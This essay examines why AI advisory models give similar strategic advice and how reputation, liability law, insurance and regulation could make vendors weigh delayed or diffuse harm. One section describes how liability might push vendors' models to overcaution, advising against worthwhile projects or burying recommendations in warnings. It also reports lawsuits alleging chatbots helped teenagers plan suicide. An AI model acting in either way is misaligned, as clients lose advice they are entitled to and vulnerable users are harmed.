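Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

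That last result matters for herding. In the two-advisor example, disagreement looks bad because only good advisors see the same evidence. If the best AI models also make similar mistakes, a client has some reason to suspect that a model that disagrees with the others is weaker.

Forecasts are closer to strategic advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the earlier formula for correlated results, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

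Models' errors also tend to be more alike when the models can't have learned the answers in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude and two Qwen models on prediction-market events. The correlation between their errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later ones. Between Claude and Qwen models, it rose from 0.32 to 0.53. The paper suggests that all the models hedge in the same way, by keeping their forecasts close to how often such events usually happen.

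A client who consults several models may gain less than expected. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Changing providers may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models to judge which of two answers was better, and found an error correlation of 0.42 between judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges.

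Some models' errors are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The same two vendors' models had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so how independent two advisors are depends a good deal on the question. A client also can't judge independence by reading the answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and found that pairs whose answers were more similar in meaning were not detectably more likely to fail together.

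### The same strategic advice

The most direct evidence on strategy comes from *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), in which seven leading models chose between two options in each of seven business dilemmas, 50 times per model. Nearly all the models favoured a distinctive product over low costs, long-term over short-term performance, and using AI to help workers over using it to replace them. The models differed substantially on only one dilemma, whether to explore new markets or get more out of existing ones.

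In over 15,000 further trials with ChatGPT, describing the company's industry and circumstances changed the share of these favoured answers by only 11 per cent on average. Rewording the request had almost no effect on two of the dilemmas. It had more effect on the other five, but mostly because reversing the order of the options changed the answer. The single sentence that made a model's financial advice much bolder in the earlier finding specified how much risk to take, whereas most of these prompts left the direction open. Clients who don't know which way they want the advice to lean are therefore most likely to get the standard answer.

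The models' standard answer leans towards restraint. Romasanta and colleagues warn that models will keep recommending collaboration and long-term sustainability, which means pressing rivals less and shifting less cost into the future. That counts against the idea that the market has already made default advice aggressive in those two senses. However, the models were choosing between labels, and "collaboration" sounds nicer than "competition". The researchers attribute the preference to the pleasant associations such words have in the training text. A model that prefers the word "collaboration" might still recommend a price war when given a competitor's accounts.

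*AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that different models gave similar advice on personal finance. They were bolder than people's actual behaviour in recommending share ownership more often and in larger proportions, but more cautious in recommending bigger savings buffers.

### Sameness without herding

Models trained on much the same text can give the same advice even if no vendor knows what the others' models recommend. None of these similarities therefore shows that vendors are copying each other to protect their reputations.

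Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, distinguished similarity that arises by itself from similarity that players choose because it benefits them. They asked 16 models and 301 Americans to name a city, a colour and ten other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to give a different answer from another player. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

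| Task | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 9% | 27% |

The top row measures similarity when there was no incentive to agree. Even then, different models matched more often than people who were trying to match. Giving the models an incentive to coordinate raised their agreement by another 16 points. They were worse than people at deliberately differing, especially from a copy of themselves. Two rivals who ask the same model for an unexpected move may therefore get the same one.

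Vendors could herd by training a model until its advice resembles the market leader's. The evidence on whether models are converging is mixed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released from 2024 to 2026. Of the 21 measures of difference between models that clearly changed, 14 increased. But those 14 mostly concern wording, detail and layout, and the overall meaning of the models' answers became more similar. A better test of herding would track whether a vendor's new versions move towards a rival's recommendations soon after the rival's release, and whether small vendors move more than large ones.

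The result for clients is much the same whether vendors give similar advice by accident or on purpose. A vendor can benefit from sharing the blame without intending to.

### If every advisor recommends the same race

Suppose three vendors each advise 1,000 shipping companies, and all three recommend ordering new ships before competitors do. This advice is aggressive in the sense that it presses rivals harder. Three years later there are too many ships and freight rates collapse. If 300 furious clients leave each vendor and divide evenly between the other two, each vendor also gains 300 and still has 1,000. Clients who check what the other vendors recommended will have even less reason to move.

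All three vendors could still lose customers if shipping companies go bankrupt or stop using AI for strategy. But one vendor's restraint would not have prevented the glut, because the other two vendors' clients would have ordered ships anyway.

A vendor that had recommended holding back could gain customers after the collapse, provided it hadn't lost too many beforehand. If it started with 1,000 clients and a tenth left each year while the race looked profitable, it would have 729 after three years and need to win 12 per cent of its rivals' clients to recover its losses. If the collapse took ten years, it would have 349 left and need to win a quarter of its rivals' clients. Clients would also have to believe that its warning showed good judgement, and Denrell and Fang's work gives them a reason to doubt it, since a vendor that predicts a collapse every year will eventually be right.

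Even good advice can do harm when everyone follows it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that when everyone adopts the same algorithm, the overall result can be worse even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them had, because its errors hit everyone at once. In the paper's own simulations of freight markets, AI agents that chose carriers agreed extremely closely at first, but how long they did so depended on how the market was organised, including how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Rising shipyard prices might likewise persuade some clients to hold back, whatever their advisors recommended.

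### When caution earns a good name

Reputation can reward careful advice if carelessness would lose a vendor enough future business. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the general argument in 1981. A seller of a good product charges more than the product costs to make, and would lose that extra profit if buyers discovered that it had lowered the quality. The seller keeps quality high if the future profit is worth more than what it could gain by cheating buyers now.

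For an AI vendor, let careful advice earn a profit of $\pi$ a year, and let careless advice earn an extra $g$ a year until clients notice after $T$ years. The vendor then loses a share $q$ of its original profit for good. If it discounts future profits at a rate $r$ a year, it will stay careful as long as

$$\frac{g}{\pi} < \frac{q}{(1+r)^T-1}.$$

With a discount rate of 10 per cent, reputation can deter carelessness that would raise yearly profit by up to the following amounts.

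| Clients notice after | Vendor loses all its profit | Vendor loses a tenth of its profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000% | 100% |
| 5 years | 164% | 16% |
| 30 years | 6% | 0.6% |

Reputation works very well when failures come to light quickly and clients know whom to blame, but it is nearly useless against harm that takes decades to appear. A vendor unsure of surviving that long would discount the future even more heavily. Competition also weakens reputation's effect if it drives down profits, as Becker and Milbourn suspected it had for the credit-rating agencies.

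Different kinds of bad advice meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Failure | Do clients see it? | How soon? | Can they trace it to one vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented figure in a board paper | Yes, if someone checks | Days | Yes |
| A takeover that loses money | Yes | A few years | Partly, since luck also matters |
| A shipping race that ends in a glut | Yes | A few years | No, every vendor recommended it |
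| A waste pond that leaks | Perhaps | 30 years | Only if the company kept the advice |

A vendor can earn a reputation for accuracy much more easily than one for restraint. A client who catches an invented figure can cancel the subscription that week. But if a vendor talks a client out of a disastrous takeover, nobody sees the disaster, and the client may remember only that a competitor bought the company instead.

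In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a seller who gave them a bad product. But the mining company with the waste pond got what it wanted, and most of the damage falls on people who never bought any advice. If no client leaves, $q$ is zero, and reputation doesn't deter such advice, even if the leak is discovered the next day and everyone knows which model recommended the pond.

Customers may sometimes punish a vendor for harming other people, or reward one for refusing to, as some may have done after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But they have to know what the vendor did, and companies rarely publish the advice they receive. A reputation for restraint would be worth more to a vendor if banks offered cheaper loans to mining companies whose advisors were known to reject leaky ponds. To do that, the banks would need to see the advice and know that the company had followed it.

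## Whether liability can price delayed and diffuse harm

Customers have little reason to punish a vendor for harming people who never bought its advice. A court can order the vendor to compensate those people, and the prospect of paying can lead the vendor to change its advice before any harm occurs.

Part of this effect works through the client. The mining company's advisor recommended the leaky waste pond because the company expected to pay only $1 million of the $30 million in damage. If the company had expected to pay more than the $10 million the pond saved it, the same advisor would have recommended proper disposal. If the vendor is liable too, it has its own reason to train the model not to recommend the pond, even to clients who would profit from it. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) explains that, in the ideal case, people who must pay for all the harm they cause, and can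 afford to, go ahead only when the benefits exceed the expected harm, and they take the right amount of care.

### What $1 billion weighs today

Advisors are a long way from that ideal. If advice causes harm $H$ after $t$ years, a claim succeeds with probability $p$, the court gives the vendor a share $s$ of the blame, and the vendor discounts future costs at a yearly rate $r$, then the harm weighs

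$$L=\frac{H\,p\,s}{(1+r)^t}$$

in the vendor's decision today. The table works this out for $1 billion of harm in 15 years, with illustrative figures for the rest.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harm when it happens | $1 billion |
| Discounted over 15 years at 8% | $315 million |
| 5% chance of a successful claim | $15.8 million |
| 2% share of the blame | $315,000 |

One good contract could be worth more to a vendor than its 2 per cent share of the liability. A client that bore the other 98 per cent would still count only $15.4 million.

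Discounting can be fair to the victims. A company that invested $315 million at 8 per cent would have $1 billion when the harm occurred. But the law rarely makes anyone set the money aside, and the company may not exist by then.

Over longer periods, discounting alone can stop liability from deterring harm. If the mining company were certain to pay the full $30 million in 30 years, that payment would be worth just under $3 million today, and a faithful advisor would still recommend the pond. The advice would change only if the company's discount rate were below about 3.7 per cent a year, lower than most companies use.

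### Defendants who escape or can't pay

In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), liability falls short because victims may never sue and injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call an injurer who never reaches court a "disappearing defendant". An injurer who can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof.

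Courts could in principle make up for missing lawsuits with higher damages. If only one claim in 20 succeeds, awards of 20 times the harm would restore vendors' incentive to avoid it. But a vendor held liable for $1 billion of harm would owe $20 billion, and many more vendors would be unable to pay.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how limited assets affect the care people and firms take. A start-up with $100 million might have a strategy tool with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Checks costing $5 million would cut that chance to 0.4 per cent, preventing $6 million of expected harm, so they are worth doing. But the start-up can't lose more than its $100 million, so the checks would save it only $600,000 in expected losses, and it skips them.

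The assets this vendor would need before the checks paid for themselves depend on the legal standard. Under strict liability, which makes a vendor pay for harm however careful it was, it would need $833 million. Under a negligence rule that frees it from liability once it has run the checks, $500 million would be enough. The largest AI companies could pay damages of $1 billion, but many small firms that build strategy tools on their models could not.

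### Why claims against an advisor fail

A vendor's most obvious defence is that the client made the decision. Courts sometimes hold people responsible for harm they foreseeably encouraged others to do, but the client is easier to hold responsible, so the example gives the vendor only 2 per cent of the blame. VentureBeat reported that under the RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, professionals such as doctors and lawyers would stay liable for how they use AI, while developers that published detailed documentation would get protection from lawsuits.

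Blame is even harder to assign when many parties contributed to the harm. If 3,000 shipping companies order too many ships on the advice of three vendors and freight rates collapse, the collapse would have happened without any one client's order. Joint and several liability helps in simpler cases, because it lets a victim collect the whole award from any one responsible party. Under this rule, if every other liable party in the $1 billion example were bankrupt, the vendor's expected cost would rise fiftyfold, to $15.8 million. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would let state courts apply the rule to everyone in an AI model's supply chain.

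Much of the damage from aggressive strategy is also purely financial, and courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for financial losses. In the *Ultramares* case of 1931, New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover from accountants for a merely negligent audit, because it feared exposing them to unlimited claims. An airline that loses its best route to a rival acting on hard-line advice usually has no claim, because fierce competition is legal. Liability is therefore better suited to advice that shifts physical harm onto outsiders than to advice that puts competitive pressure on rivals.

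Disclaimers matter most between vendor and client. A contract can cap what the client may recover and make the client cover the vendor's costs if someone else sues, but it can't take away the rights of third parties who didn't sign it. Warnings may still help a vendor against third parties. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI partly because the journalist using ChatGPT had received warnings that its output could be wrong. The proposed AI LEAD Act would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

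Even if the legal deadline has not passed, a victim who sues after 15 years may struggle to prove what advice the company received, especially if the company has deleted its chat records.

Legal immunity further limits liability when governments use AI advisors. American law allows some negligence suits against the federal government, but not over policy judgements, wartime combat or harm suffered abroad. Foreign courts usually won't judge another state's military acts either. Contractors can also defend themselves by showing they built equipment to precise government specifications, though it's unclear how that defence would apply to a model that gives advice. For an advisor to a defence ministry, $p$ may be close to zero.

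### What European law will cover

EU law removes several of these obstacles for ordinary people. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software supplied as an online service among the products covered. The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Models placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules, but developers replace models often, so this exception should soon matter little.

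Under the directive, a vendor can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, and can't reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the damage. If two companies in the supply chain are liable, the victim can recover full compensation from either. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence. If the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it, though the vendor may rebut the presumption.

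The rules on who can claim, and for what, are much narrower. The table applies the rules to people harmed by a leaking waste pond, assuming they could prove that a defective AI model was a cause.

| Harm | Covered? | Final deadline after the model went on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Illness that takes years to appear | Yes | 25 years |
| Damage to a family's home | Yes | 10 years |
| Damage to fields used only for farming | No | None |
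| A bottling company's lost sales | No, only people can claim | None |

Victims must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Damage to a home after 15 years would be too late for a claim, although an illness that develops slowly might still qualify. A pond that leaks after 30 years is too late under every deadline.

A claimant also has to show that bad advice makes software defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI model is more clearly a product than a column is, and it can malfunction, but it worked as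 intended if it recommended the pond because that was best for the client.

The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have reached further by supporting fault-based claims under national law, including those of businesses. It would have created a rebuttable presumption that an AI provider's or user's fault caused the harm, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

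Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several of them see recent incidents with AI agents as evidence that the law leaves people and businesses exposed.

### American suits and bills

In the United States, people have mostly sued over what chatbots told vulnerable users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan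 his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

These cases are terrible, but they are legally much easier than a case about strategic advice. The victim was the user, the harm followed within months, and the families had records of the conversations. The people below the waste pond would have none of these advantages.

Bills in Congress concentrate on AI systems that act without permission. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). That rule would suit a case where a model broke into another company's computers, but it fits faithful advice poorly because the client wanted the advice and then chose to follow it. When they announced the outline, the sponsors stressed civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and said states could go further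 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms if they had published their safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

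### Insurers back away

Liability insurance could bring forward the cost of distant harm, because insurers charge for expected claims in today's premiums. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the industry, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialist insurers do sell AI policies.

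One reason for caution is that similar advice can cause many clients to lose money at the same time. If 1,000 clients each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. When the losses are independent, the annual total exceeds $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients follow the same model and fail together, the expected annual payment is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion once a century on average.

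Insurance exclusions have a mixed effect on advice. A wealthy client that loses its cover has to pay for any harm it causes, so a faithful advisor will take that harm more seriously. A client with few assets may go on as before, and its victims then have no insurer to collect from.

### Software that recommended rents

The law did reach an advisory product in the case of RealPage, which sold software that recommended what rent landlords should charge for each apartment. The Justice Department alleged that the software drew on private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. RealPage also hosted meetings where competitors exchanged sensitive information. ProPublica reported that one landlord told the company it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software, and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer says the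 company's use of data led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments.

This advice was aggressive in shifting costs onto tenants, but gentle towards rival landlords.

ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022, and tenants soon sued. The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and six large landlords in January 2025. It proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, just over three years after the article. In July 2026 it filed a proposed judgment against another of the landlords, Willow Bridge.

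Under the proposed settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data once it is at least a year old. It must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. As Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains, the software can still use a landlord's own data and public information at run time, so landlords can keep buying advice on how to charge more.

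In its deal with the federal government, RealPage paid nothing, admitted no wrongdoing and said it had already made or planned the changes. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) called the deal a green light for algorithmic price-fixing.

Some of its clients did pay. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay $50 million to tenants and, according to Courthouse News, $7 million to nine states. If the software had raised the rent on all those apartments by $6 a month, the extra rent would have covered both payments within a year. In June 2026 a judge approved another $7 million deal between the states and the landlord LivCor (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026)).

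Conditions for enforcement were unusually good. Tenants were already paying the higher rents, prosecutors could compare rents before and after adoption, and one company held the records. American antitrust law also lets private victims claim triple damages, which makes up for some harm that nobody sues over. Most importantly, agreements between competitors to align prices were already illegal. The Justice Department (2026) argued in its Willow Bridge filing that the landlords had made such agreements with RealPage by licensing its products and sharing data to run them. By contrast, three vendors that independently told shipping companies to order more ships would have made no agreement with anyone.

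### Making vendors pay more, or pay sooner

Several proposals would make vendors give more weight to future harm. The most ambitious comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked such a disaster, a court would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm for which it could never collect compensation afterwards.

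For example, suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected uncollectable harm is $100 million, so Weil's rule would make the developer pay that amount on top of the $1 million, even though the catastrophe didn't happen.

A jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, and an error of a factor of ten would move the award by $90 million or more. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and Weil's punitive damages would be 100 times the compensation in this example. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. A court might treat a risk to those people differently from an injury, but developers would contest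 that distinction.

Weil's approach also depends on a small accident happening first. That is plausible for AI systems that escape control, but a waste pond might show no sign of trouble for 30 years. The approach is therefore better suited to harm that is too large to pay for than to harm that arrives too late.

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a state law that would impose strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and they would have six years from discovering the injury to sue, which avoids the EU's fixed deadlines. Contracts could not waive liability or force victims into arbitration. But strict liability doesn't ensure that a vendor can pay, and damages from catastrophes are the most likely to exceed what a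 company owns.

Compulsory insurance addresses that problem, but Shavell found that it improves care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. An insurer could test a strategy model before covering it, but clients could still instruct it to give bolder advice. Professional liability policies also usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the insurer that sets this year's premium has no reason to charge for a claim that arrives in 15 years. If insurers refuse to sell the required cover, vendors can't legally operate.

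Requiring a deposit from the client at the start may be easier. Since 1977 American coal companies have had to post a bond before mining, which they get back after restoring the land. If the mining company had to deposit $15 million until it could show that the pond was safe, it would lose $1.2 million a year in returns at 8 per cent. The pond would then cost more than it saved, and any faithful advisor would see that immediately. Nobody would need to sue or find out which AI model the company had consulted. However, someone has to know in advance that ponds leak and set the bond high enough, which is difficult for an unfamiliar kind of harm.

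### Advice written for the courtroom

Heavy liability could also make advisors uselessly defensive. Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that do little for patients. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) that when American states limited malpractice liability, spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with little effect on deaths or complications.

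AI vendors could face a stronger temptation to be overcautious, because they keep so little of the benefit of good advice. A factory might be worth $10 million to a client and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected damage is only $100,000, so the factory is well worth building. But a vendor that earns $200 a month from the client and expects to bear a tenth of the damage would face an expected loss of $10,000 if it recommended the factory. It would do better to advise against building, or to bury the recommendation in warnings and tell the client to ask an engineer.

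This objection is much weaker against liability for clients. The factory's owner can expect to pay the full $100,000 and still make $9.9 million, so a faithful advisor would tell the owner to go ahead. This is a good reason to hold clients mainly responsible when they can pay, and to pursue vendors when clients can't pay or when the vendor hid a danger the client couldn't have seen.

Negligence law can also encourage conformity, since courts often judge professionals partly by what others in the field do. If every vendor's model advised clients to race to ship, each vendor could cite the others' advice as evidence that its own was reasonable. A vendor whose model was alone in advising clients to hold back would lack that defence if they sued over missed profits.

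### Rules set in advance

Governments can forbid a harmful choice before anyone makes it, instead of relying on liability afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

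For strategic advice, these considerations conflict. Some favour liability, because a company and its advisor usually know far more about a proposed takeover than any regulator could, and courts need to act only if something goes wrong. But when pollution takes decades to appear, the defendant may be gone or no one may sue, which favours rules. A requirement to line every waste pond applies however long the damage takes to appear, and it also binds the company's competitors.

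Rules about the AI models themselves are less likely to help with this kind of harm. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous, although Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they would find it much harder to test whether its advice on cutting costs is acceptable or just shifts costs onto someone else, because that often depends on facts about a particular site or market.

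In Shavell's model, using liability and regulation together generally works better than using either alone, since each covers some of the other's gaps. The Illinois bill would largely replace liability with regulation, by giving a developer immunity from most claims over critical harms if it published its safety plans. If the plans missed a danger, people injured as a result could recover damages only by proving that the developer had been reckless or had meant to cause harm.
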